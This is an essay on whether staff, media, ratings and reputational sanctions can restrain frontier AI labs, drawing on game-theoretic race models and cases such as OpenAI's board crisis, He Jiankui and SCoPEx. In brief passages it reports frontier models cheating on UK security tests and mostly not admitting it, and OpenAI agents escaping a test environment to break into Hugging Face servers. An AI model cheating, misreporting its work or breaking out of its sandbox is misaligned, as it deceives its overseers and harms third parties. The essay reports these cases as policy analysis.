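The most effective use of staff power at any frontier lab so far was the campaign to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and its duty was to the company's mission of making AI benefit humanity rather than to maximizing profit. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By Monday, hundreds of employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him, and the total soon passed 700 out of about 770. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

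It isn't clear that the board was trying to slow down risky work. A law firm that later reviewed Altman's dismissal concluded that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for it, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. On either account, the board dismissed a chief executive it no longer trusted, and the staff forced it to take him back.

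The researchers in the invented example above kept quiet because each expected to be alone in objecting. At OpenAI the list of signatures grew in public, so employees could see that others were signing. Microsoft had offered to hire them all, so signing carried little risk of unemployment. They also had one simple demand, which the board could meet in a day.

Employees also had a financial reason to sign the letter. OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the turmoil put that sale at risk. Many staff were surely loyal to Altman or angry at how little the board had explained, and some reportedly felt pressure from colleagues to sign. But a protest is much easier to organize when it protects everyone's shares than when it threatens them. If the board had kept Altman and staff had wanted a dangerous model delayed, the staff would have had to risk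 their own money.

Miller and others who hope that staff will restrain the labs have to explain why staff would use their power to do so. The 700 signatures show that a lab can't survive losing nearly all its staff, and that a board or manager who tries to impose caution may need the staff's agreement first.

### What weakens the staff's hand

Shares give employees a reason to want their lab to succeed. An engineer with $5 million in shares that they can't sell until the company goes public would lose some of that money if a scandal delayed the listing, even if the engineer was right about the danger. Most employees receive their shares over several years, so those who leave early give up the rest. Steinhorn traces the weakness of technology unions partly to this kind of pay, which dates back to Hewlett-Packard's stock schemes in the late 1930s.

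Offers from rivals make it easy for researchers to leave, which should worry an employer. But a researcher who leaves in protest may end up doing the same work at an equally careless lab. The threat to quit restrains the industry only if some researchers are willing to move to a more careful lab or stop frontier AI work altogether.

Many researchers at American labs come from abroad, and some depend on their employer for their visa. Someone on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A famous scientist could probably find a new sponsor quickly, but a junior engineer with a family has far more to lose from an argument with a manager. Labs can therefore expect less open dissent from employees who depend on them for a visa, even those who disapprove in private.

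Employees' strongest leverage is that a lab can't easily do without them, but AI is weakening it. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind over its military work, told Steinhorn that labs could not withstand a strike because their models need constant maintenance. That holds only as long as people do the maintenance. As AI agents take over more of the coding and experiments, a lab could keep going for longer with fewer staff, and those it still needed would probably be senior people with the most shares. DeepMind's organizers told Steinhorn that they want their union now, before the company can claim that software could replace them.

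## Whether outsiders can see what a lab does

An engineer whose team skips a test knows about it the same day, but customers, officials and researchers elsewhere have to rely on what the lab publishes, what journalists report, and what testers can find in the finished product. These sources determine the chance that an audience learns of a risky act (p in the deterrence condition) and how often the audience blames a lab that did nothing wrong.

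### How accurate the reports must be

The simulation in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, by Henrique Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, lets us calculate how good the reporting has to be. Its players are users and creators of AI products. A creator earns a benefit B whenever a user adopts its product, safe or not, but making the product safe costs an extra C. A user gains from adopting a safe product and loses more than that from adopting an unsafe one, but can't tell them apart without help.

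Some users adopt everything, some adopt nothing, and others go by what the media report. Good media investigate each creator and get it right with probability q, but following them slightly lowers the user's payoff. Following bad media doesn't lower the user's payoff, but they don't investigate and are right only half the time. A creator's payoff from meeting a user depends on the user's policy.

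| What the user does | Safe creator earns | Unsafe creator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts nothing | −C | 0 |
| Adopts everything | B − C | B |
| Follows bad media | 0.5B − C | 0.5B |
| Follows good media | qB − C | (1 − q)B |

Unless users follow good media, the unsafe creator always earns exactly C more than the safe one. Blind trust, blind distrust and coin-toss journalism all reward cutting corners, because none of them treats a safe creator better than an unsafe one. If every user follows good media, safety pays when

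qB − C > (1 − q)B

which rearranges to

(2q − 1)B > C

Suppose the benefit is 10 and the cost of safety is 4. Then 2q − 1 must exceed 0.4, so q, the probability that a report is right, must exceed 0.7. If reports are right 90% of the time, a safe creator earns 5 and an unsafe one earns 1. At 60%, the safe creator earns 2 and the unsafe one earns 4. The required accuracy rises with the cost of safety. At a cost of 9, the media would have to be right more than 95% of the time, and at a cost above 10, even perfect reporting would not make safety the more profitable choice.

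This is the deterrence condition, adjusted for media mistakes. C is the gain from cutting corners, B is the loss when a user leaves, and 2q − 1 is the chance that the media catch an unsafe creator minus the chance that they wrongly condemn a safe one.

Real users don't all follow the news. If only a share s of them follow good media and the rest adopt everything, safety is worthwhile when s(2q − 1)B > C. With the same benefit and cost and 90% accuracy, more than half of users must follow good media. When B is 0.4 and q is 0.9, safety should be worthwhile up to a cost of 0.32 if all users follow good media, but in the study's simulations cooperation collapsed at a cost of roughly 0.25, probably because some users were always ignoring good media.

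An accuracy of 70% is easy to reach for some products. The paper opens with a Google search feature that suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. People could judge that answer for themselves, and Google adjusted the feature after they mocked it. But nobody can tell from a chatbot's answers whether its maker gave testers four weeks to test it or one.

### Why people stop checking

Good reporting also reduces its own audience. Suppose a user gains 10 from a safe product, loses 20 from an unsafe one, and loses 1 by following good media, which is right 90% of the time.

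| Share of creators who are safe | User who adopts everything | User who follows good media |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 7.45 |

Users benefit from paying for news about creators when one creator in five is unsafe, but they do better by trusting everybody when only one in twenty is, because the fees and false alarms then outweigh the harm avoided. Once more than about 89% of creators are safe, users stop following the news, and when too few still follow it, making unsafe products becomes profitable again. Those products spread until enough users get hurt that the news is worth reading.

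In the simulations, populations that began well kept going through this cycle without settling into steady safety. Of more than a million starting mixes of users and creators, 38.6% ended with every creator unsafe and every user refusing to adopt anything. That state is hard to escape because a creator who becomes safe pays the extra cost and still finds no customers. Populations did escape when players could occasionally try a new strategy at random.

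For AI labs, the recovery is the worrying part of the cycle because it depends on people getting hurt and then changing their minds. Users can do that after a chatbot gives them bad medical advice, but it would be terrible if people had to learn the same lesson from a pandemic.

The researchers acknowledge that their model covers only harm to users. If an unsafe product hurt only strangers, every user would gain from adopting it, so its maker would lose nothing even if a newspaper were always right about the product.

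### What the ratings can see

Several organizations now rate the labs, which is the role of good media in the model. One is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology and has campaigned for a pause in AI development. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven experts gave grades from A to F based on evidence the institute had gathered up to 3 June 2026. Some of the experts also campaign for stricter rules, which gives companies a reason to dismiss low grades.

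The second and third columns below come from that index. The last comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have published since 2023. It scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models.

| Company | Safety grade, July 2026 | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 5.7 | −5 |
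| OpenAI | C | 5.4 | −14 |
| Google | C | 5.6 | −6 |
| Meta | D+ | 4.7 | −29 |
| xAI | F | 1.0 | new in 2025 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.0 | new in 2025 |
| Mistral | F | 0.5 | −37 |

Since the previous edition of the safety index, in late 2025, four companies' grades have fallen and only Meta's has risen. But these grades depend on what a company discloses as well as what it does. When the institute found no information about some part of a whistleblowing policy, it gave that part zero. DeepSeek would get the same score whether it protects employees who raise concerns or punishes them. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's questionnaire.

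Transparency is declining. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of about 41, down from 58 the year before and close to the 37 of 2023. Part of the fall comes from a harder test, which raised the standard for several indicators and added new ones, but some companies also stopped disclosing things they used to disclose. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to write a report on themselves, and only 30% did in 2025. Meta and OpenAI had been the two most open of the six companies scored every year, but by 2025 they were the two least open.

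IBM scored 95. Like IBM, the other high scorers sell mainly to businesses, which suggests that corporate customers ask more questions than people who use a free chatbot. The largest labs scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. That would also explain why no lab discloses enough about whether its model saw test questions during training, since a lab has little to lose by withholding information that all its rivals withhold too.

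Outsiders have the same trouble checking whether labs keep their promises. Sixteen companies, 15 in 2023 and one in 2024, made eight commitments to the White House, which covered testing models before release, protecting them from theft and earning public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping each commitment. The average score was a little over half of the available points, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

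A company with a zero there may still have kept its promise. It might guard its weights very well and keep its methods secret from thieves. But customers can't tell it from a company that does nothing, so it earns no credit for its spending on security. This case corresponds to the coin-toss row in the media model.

Outsiders can also test the models themselves, which doesn't depend on what companies publish. The UK government's AI Security Institute gives models cybersecurity tasks and counts a model as cheating if it uses a shortcut that the rules ban. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that most of the models did not admit to cheating when asked afterwards. Over 475 runs each, three OpenAI models cheated between 11.4% and 14.1% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus cheated 9.1% of the time.

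Ratings of how often a model cheats are the most promising of those described here, because a company can't improve its score by writing a better document. They also measure something customers care about, since a business doesn't want an agent that fakes results. But most outside testers see a model only shortly before its release or afterward. They learn little about how a lab uses a stronger model internally or what its managers knew when they approved a launch.

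### What a bad rating changes

There is some evidence that a poor environmental rating can lead a company to change its conduct. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied several hundred companies graded by KLD, an agency advising socially responsible investors. KLD had expanded its coverage, so many companies received their first grade for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Companies with a poor first grade later cut their toxic emissions more than companies with a better grade or none. They responded more strongly in heavily regulated industries and where improvements were cheap.

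The response to the grades is surprising because the stock market punishes polluters little beyond the expected fine. The stronger response in regulated industries suggests that managers there may have worried less about investors than about officials who might also read the grade.

Chatterji and Toffel could measure a change in conduct because American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government every year. There is no such measure of a lab's carelessness, so a rating agency mostly has to grade documents, which are the easiest thing for a lab to improve. For example, the researchers behind the 2024 transparency index asked companies to report on themselves, and each company they had also scored in 2023 released new information, on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Some of it was useful, such as the computing power used in training, but much of it disappeared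 the following year.

### Documents that criticism extracted

Criticizing a specific gap has often worked faster than giving a lab a general grade. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning its existence. Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and told former employees it would not enforce them.

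This change mattered because it freed people to speak who had been afraid to. It was also unusually easy to win. The story rested on the company's own documents, so it was hard to dispute, and dropping the terms delayed no product. Current employees also had a personal interest, because each would leave one day and most held shares. Two months later, Anthropic publicly renounced such clauses in its severance agreements.

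OpenAI responded quite differently to another complaint that month. Jan Leike, who had led the team working on how to control much more capable AI, resigned and said that the company had neglected safety. *OpenAI Exodus*, a commentary on the departures, reports Leike's charge that the team was short of resources and that OpenAI had not given it the computing power it had publicly promised, a fifth of what the company had secured by mid-2023. OpenAI responded by dissolving the team. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes this as a pattern at technology companies, which prioritize a safety team for a while, then cut its funding, and when its members protest, disband it and announce that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

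Honoring the promise would have taken computing power away from products, while the lab gave up almost nothing by dropping the non-disparagement terms. G in the deterrence condition was therefore large for the promise and tiny for the non-disparagement terms, though the bad publicity was about the same.

In 2025 critics turned to missing safety documents. Labs usually publish a model card or system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran and the dangers they found. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a model card only about three weeks later. Several experts called it thin and pointed out that it didn't mention Google's safety framework. Google later published more, but in August some 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing it of breaking a promise made at an international summit in Seoul.

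xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized it publicly by name, which people at rival labs seldom do, and about six weeks after the launch xAI published one. The company had given way to criticism before. In February 2025 somebody changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, so that it censored certain political content. After another unauthorized change in May, it made racially charged statements. xAI then put the prompts online and promised to keep them up to date. When the Future of Life Institute checked in 2026, the last update dated from December 2025.

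### Whether conduct changed too

A published card is useful because it gives critics specifics to argue about. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of what companies had disclosed about their tests, notes that Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for biological risks but not chemical ones. Outsiders could not have raised this if Anthropic had published nothing.

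Still, xAI's later record suggests that a company can supply the document without changing what it does. The institute's 2026 index found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests, with no data on whether its models could automate AI research. It found no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI's grade fell from D to F. Publishing Grok's instructions also did not prevent the scandal a few months later over photographs altered to undress people.

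The larger labs have written longer safety frameworks while removing some of their most demanding promises. According to the same index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to stop unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now say they would stop only if competitors did too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as the voluntary system eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that developers of frontier models rarely publish results on tests of responsible behavior, even as documented incidents increase.

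Outside testing is the best candidate for a change in conduct. The 2026 index ranks OpenAI first for assessing risks, partly because the company works with a range of outside testers. But a lab decides what those testers can see. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the company's tests of how dangerous retraining could make its open model gpt-oss, which it ran before release. OpenAI invited outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the tests, which would have taken a lot of computing power. Such a review can catch bad reasoning but would be less likely to catch a result the company had left out.

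### The people who know

Much of what the public has learned about frontier labs came from employees. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking for the freedom to share such information. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that their main request was for companies not to retaliate against people who share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan then wrote to Altman about the insiders' warnings, quoting his earlier statement that it was vital for AI companies to follow safety requirements.

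Written policies have improved since, at least at the largest labs, and Anthropic and OpenAI now publish theirs. But the Future of Life Institute's scores show gaps in protection. In July 2026 OpenAI's policy scored 10 out of 10 for protecting staff who report a breach of the company's safety framework, but 2 for protecting those who report that the company deceived outside evaluators and 0 for protecting reports to outside AI safety bodies. Anthropic and Google scored 10 on both of the last two measures. Meta had a respectable overall score but was still enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. An arbitrator has barred her from promoting the book, and she faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach.

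In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 September US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures and had made its newest model harder to audit. OpenAI also dismissed three people from its safety staff that autumn.

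Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed programs on the safety team. When the dismissals became public on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken the company's trust. A week later, the three published a four-page letter to the company's safety oversight bodies.

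*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports the three employees' accounts of their firing. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of reading an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and that she asked its IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they didn't. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter says he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. All three deny leaking concerns about OpenAI's latest model to the press.

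OpenAI disputes this. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several clear violations of its rules on handling information. It did not say what the violations were or connect them with METR or the break-in.

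Outsiders can't settle this from what the two sides have published. A company whose models can break into other firms' servers has good reason to control its secrets, and an employer may have legal reasons for not listing a former employee's faults in public. People who work with auditors also handle a lot of confidential material, so honest mistakes are likely. But when a rule is easy to break by accident, a company can easily enforce it selectively. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, recounts Leopold Aschenbrenner's side of a similar case, in which OpenAI fired him in 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said the document was a set of safety ideas, with the sensitive parts removed, that he had sent to outside researchers for comment.

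The effect of the dismissals on other staff doesn't depend much on who is right. An employee who is unsure whether an email to an auditor breaks the rules will now probably not send it, since staying silent carries no penalty. The three also fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access. Even if the company keeps working with METR on the same terms, whoever takes over Korbak's job will know that he was dismissed.

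## Whether restraint survives rivals who ignore it

A lab that gives in to disapproval usually loses time, and a rival that ignores critics can use that time to overtake it. Hermle and Leicht thought voluntary restraint could not survive this. Game theorists have worked out how strong a sanction must be for restraint to last. Embryo editing and solar geoengineering are real cases where most scientists agreed to hold back and some people went ahead anyway.

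### The race game

The basic model comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two AI developers compete over many rounds, choosing SAFE or UNSAFE in each. Each round brings in sales worth b, which they split in proportion to their speed. A safe developer spends c on precautions and works at a speed of 1, while an unsafe developer spends nothing on them and works s times as fast.

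| What a developer earns per round | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| UNSAFE | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

Two developers who work at the same speed split the sales evenly. If only one is unsafe, it takes s parts out of every s + 1. Switching from SAFE to UNSAFE therefore gains a developer

sb/(s + 1) − (b/2 − c) against a safe rival, and

b/2 − (b/(s + 1) − c) against an unsafe one.

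Both expressions simplify to the same amount:

c + b(s − 1)/(2(s + 1))

With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, a sanction makes safety the better choice only if it costs the unsafe developer more than 1.4 per round. That is the 1 saved on precautions plus 0.4 in extra sales. This total is G for a single round in the deterrence condition, so p × L has to exceed 1.4.

The threshold doesn't depend on what the rival does. A lab earns less when its rival cuts corners, but it gains no more by cutting corners too than it would against a careful rival. If ordinary sales were all that mattered, a rival's corner-cutting would be a poor excuse for doing the same. With these numbers, the threshold can never exceed 3, because even an infinitely fast developer can only take the whole market.

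### Adding the prize and the disaster

The excuse is much better when the race has a prize. Han and colleagues suppose that the first developer to finish wins a prize B, which two developers share if they finish together. A safe developer finishes in W rounds, and an unsafe one in only W/s. But a developer that always skips precautions has a probability r of a disaster that wipes out all its earnings.

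With a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds, average earnings per round come out as follows.

| Disaster risk (r) | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 121.9 | 0.6 | 61.6 |
| 0.6 | 51 | 61.0 | 0.6 | 30.8 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 15.2 | 0.6 | 7.7 |

At a risk of 0.6, both developers would be better off if both were safe, but each does better by being unsafe whatever the other does. The sanction needed to restrain a developer rises from 1.4 to about 10 per round if its rival is safe and about 30 if its rival is unsafe. A rival who ignores disapproval therefore roughly triples the sanction needed to restrain the other developer.

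When the risk of disaster is 0.9, a developer does better by staying safe if its rival is safe, but it still earns more by being reckless if its rival is reckless (7.7 versus 0.6). Two developers who trusted each other to stay safe would therefore need no sanction. Without that trust, they could race each other even if both thought disaster nearly certain.

Han and colleagues then let a population of developers imitate whoever is earning most. When the race is short and the prize is large, the outcome depends on r. If r is below 1 − 1/s, which is 0.33 here, everyone is unsafe and earns more than if everyone were safe. If r is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78, safe behavior spreads by itself. In the range between, which they call the dilemma zone, unsafe behavior takes over even though developers would earn more if all were safe.

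A developer can try to discipline its rival by starting out safe and then copying whatever the rival did last. This works in many repeated games, including very long races, where steady sales matter more than a distant prize. It fails in a short race because one slow round at the start is enough to lose the prize. So labs that believe they are close to the finish will be the hardest to restrain, even if they are wrong.

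The model leaves out the public. It measures welfare as the developers' average earnings, and a disaster mainly ruins the developer who caused it. Han and colleagues also tried spreading the damage among all the racers, but only among them, and the zones didn't change. If a disaster also killed people outside the race, safety would be worth enforcing at risks well below 0.33. A developer that expected to escape some of the damage would also need outside pressure at risks above 0.78.

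### Punishing every risk, or only broken promises

Developers in the race can also punish one another. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), a safe developer that sees its rival skip precautions can slow the rival down, but this slows the safe developer too. The paper's examples are mostly informal reputational sanctions, such as reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media and refusing to share or collaborate.

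Punishment reduced unsafe behavior in the dilemma zone even when it slowed the punisher as much as the target, whereas in most cooperation games punishment works only if it does the punisher little harm. Punishers willing to bring both sides to a standstill did better than reckless developers throughout the zone. Weaker punishment worked only in part of it.

But when punishment took little from the punisher and did the target a lot of harm, it also spread in the low-risk zone, where developers earn more by skipping precautions. There it suppressed work that would have benefited them all. An AI example would be a lab that faces the same outrage for releasing a harmless translation tool without a month of tests as for releasing a model that can design viruses.

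Rewarding safe developers, for example by sharing staff or knowledge with them, avoided this problem. In the dilemma zone, though, punishment usually worked at least as well. Developers who gave rewards always did worse than safe developers who accepted rewards and gave none, so few kept giving them. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and that punishment works better when the risk is clearly high.

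Because people rarely know the risk in advance, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) tests punishing only those who break a promise. Before the race, each developer can offer to be safe, and the deal holds only if the other agrees. Developers who refuse may take risks without punishment, but the other developer or an outside institution punishes those who agree and then cheat.

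The earnings in the table above show why this works. At a risk of 0.6, two developers who keep their promise earn 51 each, minus a small cost for making it. If one refuses to promise, the other is free to be unsafe too, so both earn 30.8 and refusing gains nothing. At a risk of 0.2, two refusers earn 61.6 each, which beats 51, so refusing spreads where taking risks earns more. Nobody has to measure the risk in either case. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) plots this rule beside a blanket punishment and no punishment, and only the promise-based rule does well in both zones.

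Some cheats survived in Han and colleagues' game when punishment was weak, and they suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation as a remedy. Outside critics would then be useful if they could identify the cheats. Players in the game know who cheated, but outsiders watching real labs often can't agree on whether a lab broke a promise. The game's deals are also between two developers. In a larger group whose promises all depend on one another, a single refusal could release everyone from their promises.

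Real developers don't all have equal influence either. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models developers in networks where a few have far more connections than the rest. Unsafe behavior became less common in these networks, and the paper suggests that steering a small, well-connected minority could change how the rest behave. The networks had a hundred players or more, so the result may not hold for a handful of labs, but it suggests watching which labs the others copy.

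### The scientists who knew about the gene-edited babies

By 2018 biologists had a norm against starting a pregnancy with an edited human embryo, because the baby would pass the changes on to later generations. In 2015 an international summit had said it would be irresponsible to do so until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Many countries also had laws against it, though RNZ (2019) notes that some of the wording was soft.

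The norm was already weaker at the edges of the field. In 2015 Junjiu Huang, a little-known researcher in Guangzhou, became the first to report using the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos. Leading Western journals rejected the paper, partly on ethical grounds, and an obscure English-language journal in Beijing published it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Years before CRISPR babies* (2018). Huang's embryos could not have become babies, so his experiment was a much smaller step than the one that followed.

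In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos. Cohen (2019) reports in *The Untold Story of the ‘Circle of Trust’* that a publicist hired by He Jiankui later listed about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected what he was doing. RNZ adds that they included leading scientists in China and the United States and at least one Chinese politician.

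Several scientists who knew about He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment disapproved, but their disapproval had almost no consequences for him. *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* (Choi and Marchione, 2019) reports that Craig Mello objected to the experiment but remained an adviser to He's company. *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (Kofler, 2019) describes other scientists who said they felt uneasy but defended their silence by saying they had been unsure of his intentions. A person who hears a private objection from someone who keeps working with him may reasonably conclude that the objection isn't very serious.

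He Jiankui was condemned as soon as news of the CRISPR babies broke, and he seems not to have expected it. Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, met him that morning and found him surprised by the criticism, according to an extract from Henry Greely's book, *Henry T Greely on He Jiankui's CRISPR babies*. His reputational loss was enormous, but the threat of it couldn't deter someone who thought his peers would applaud.

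The heaviest penalties came from the Chinese state. Within days of He Jiankui's announcement of gene-edited babies, it ordered his team to stop work, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison. He also lost his university post, and a year after the announcement no journal had published his paper. But fertility clinics had still asked him for advice, according to a headline collected by The Scientist. Genetic Literacy Project's *There’s still a lot we don’t know about China’s controversial CRISPR babies* (2019) reports that Doudna wrote in 2019 that a moratorium was no longer strong enough and that the field needed regulation.

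For several years nobody in the mainstream openly tried to follow He Jiankui. In 2025 a few American startups began raising money to develop embryo editing. Cathy Tie, an entrepreneur who had been in a relationship with He Jiankui, co-founded one of them, Manhattan Genomics. Another, Preventive, raised about $30 million, and The Wall Street Journal reported that its backers included Sam Altman of OpenAI. Preventive said it would do laboratory research first and attempt pregnancies only if the method proved safe.

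The startups depend less on the opinion of other scientists than university laboratories do, because their money comes from investors who may see the taboo as a business opportunity. Investment continued after professional societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium in May 2025. The law is a larger obstacle. Since late 2015 Congress has barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

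But the norm also limited people who didn't share it, because the skills and equipment were concentrated in universities. While university scientists held back, few others could go ahead. The norm held for roughly seven years and probably prevented some births that would have harmed children. It weakened as the technique became easier and people whose reputations depended on other audiences could hire those who knew how to use it.

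### The balloon that Harvard never flew

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, for example by releasing particles high in the atmosphere. Many climate scientists oppose even small outdoor experiments. They worry about side effects and fear that the prospect of a cheap fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

Researchers at Harvard planned an experiment called SCoPEx, in which a balloon would release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust 20 kilometers up and measure the effects. They had an independent advisory committee and planned to publish the results. In 2021 they wanted to test the balloon in northern Sweden without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected along with environmental groups, and the committee recommended a halt. The balloon had never flown when Harvard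 announced the end of the project in March 2024.

By then a startup called Make Sunsets was already releasing its own balloons. In 2022 one of its founders launched balloons containing a few grams of sulfur dioxide in Mexico without seeking permission. Geoengineering researchers criticized the company, and in January 2023 the Mexican government said it would ban such experiments. Make Sunsets moved its launches to the United States and kept selling "cooling credits." In 2025 a better-funded company, Stardust Solutions, raised $60 million to develop particles and a system for spreading them.

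Here disapproval drove out the people who cared about it and left the others. Harvard had a reputation to protect and a committee that took objections seriously, so critics could stop its experiment with letters. Make Sunsets had neither, and the publicity probably helped it sell credits. The public lost an experiment whose results everyone could have read, while private ones went ahead with less oversight.

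The damage so far is small, because a few balloons of sulfur dioxide have no measurable effect on the climate. Make Sunsets might also have started regardless of what Harvard did. Stardust hopes to sell to governments, so it can't ignore officials as easily as Make Sunsets can ignore professors.

Neither field has a prize like the one in the race game. A careful embryologist loses little if someone else goes first, and Harvard didn't revive SCoPEx when Stardust raised its money. Restraint survived reckless rivals in these fields because the people who held back gave up so little. AI labs believe that whoever falls behind may lose everything, so their restraint is much more fragile.

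### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the strongest safety promise any frontier lab had made. Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with a version that no longer implied it would pause.

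Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites the problem in the race game as its reason, calling it a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Gallagher recounts that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME it made no sense to make promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The policy also says this situation has not yet arisen, so Anthropic gave up the promise in anticipation of it.

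Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. It said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, but a longer laboratory trial still gave ambiguous results. It also said that the US government had turned against regulation, and that some of the protections stronger models needed were more than any single company could provide. According to a RAND report it cited, nobody can yet secure a model against the most capable state hackers.

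Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, disagrees with the race-game explanation on one important point. In Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says the situation today is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer mutual restraint but neither can trust the other. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by one lab as an opportunity.

Developers act on their own estimates of the risk, so the effect of disapproval depends partly on what they believe. Suppose one lab estimates the risk r at 0.6 and its rival estimates it at 0.2. The first would accept a deal in which both are safe. The rival expects to earn more if both are unsafe, so it would refuse any such deal. To restrain it, critics would have to raise its estimate of the risk or impose a very large penalty.

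Karnofsky also writes that the old promise worked inside the company because missing a public target would be embarrassing, and that it didn't need to be unbreakable. He credits this pressure with pushing Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which needed cooperation from teams with other priorities. The promise to pause had a worse effect. People felt "enormous" pressure to conclude that a model hadn't crossed the next threshold, because admitting that it had could have forced a very damaging slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgments.

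He was the person who most wanted the change, but his account fits the deterrence condition. Embarrassment was enough to secure a safety measure that took some money and staff time, but it was more likely to distort the measurements than to stop the work when a pause might have lost Anthropic its place at the frontier.

### A promise that depends on rivals

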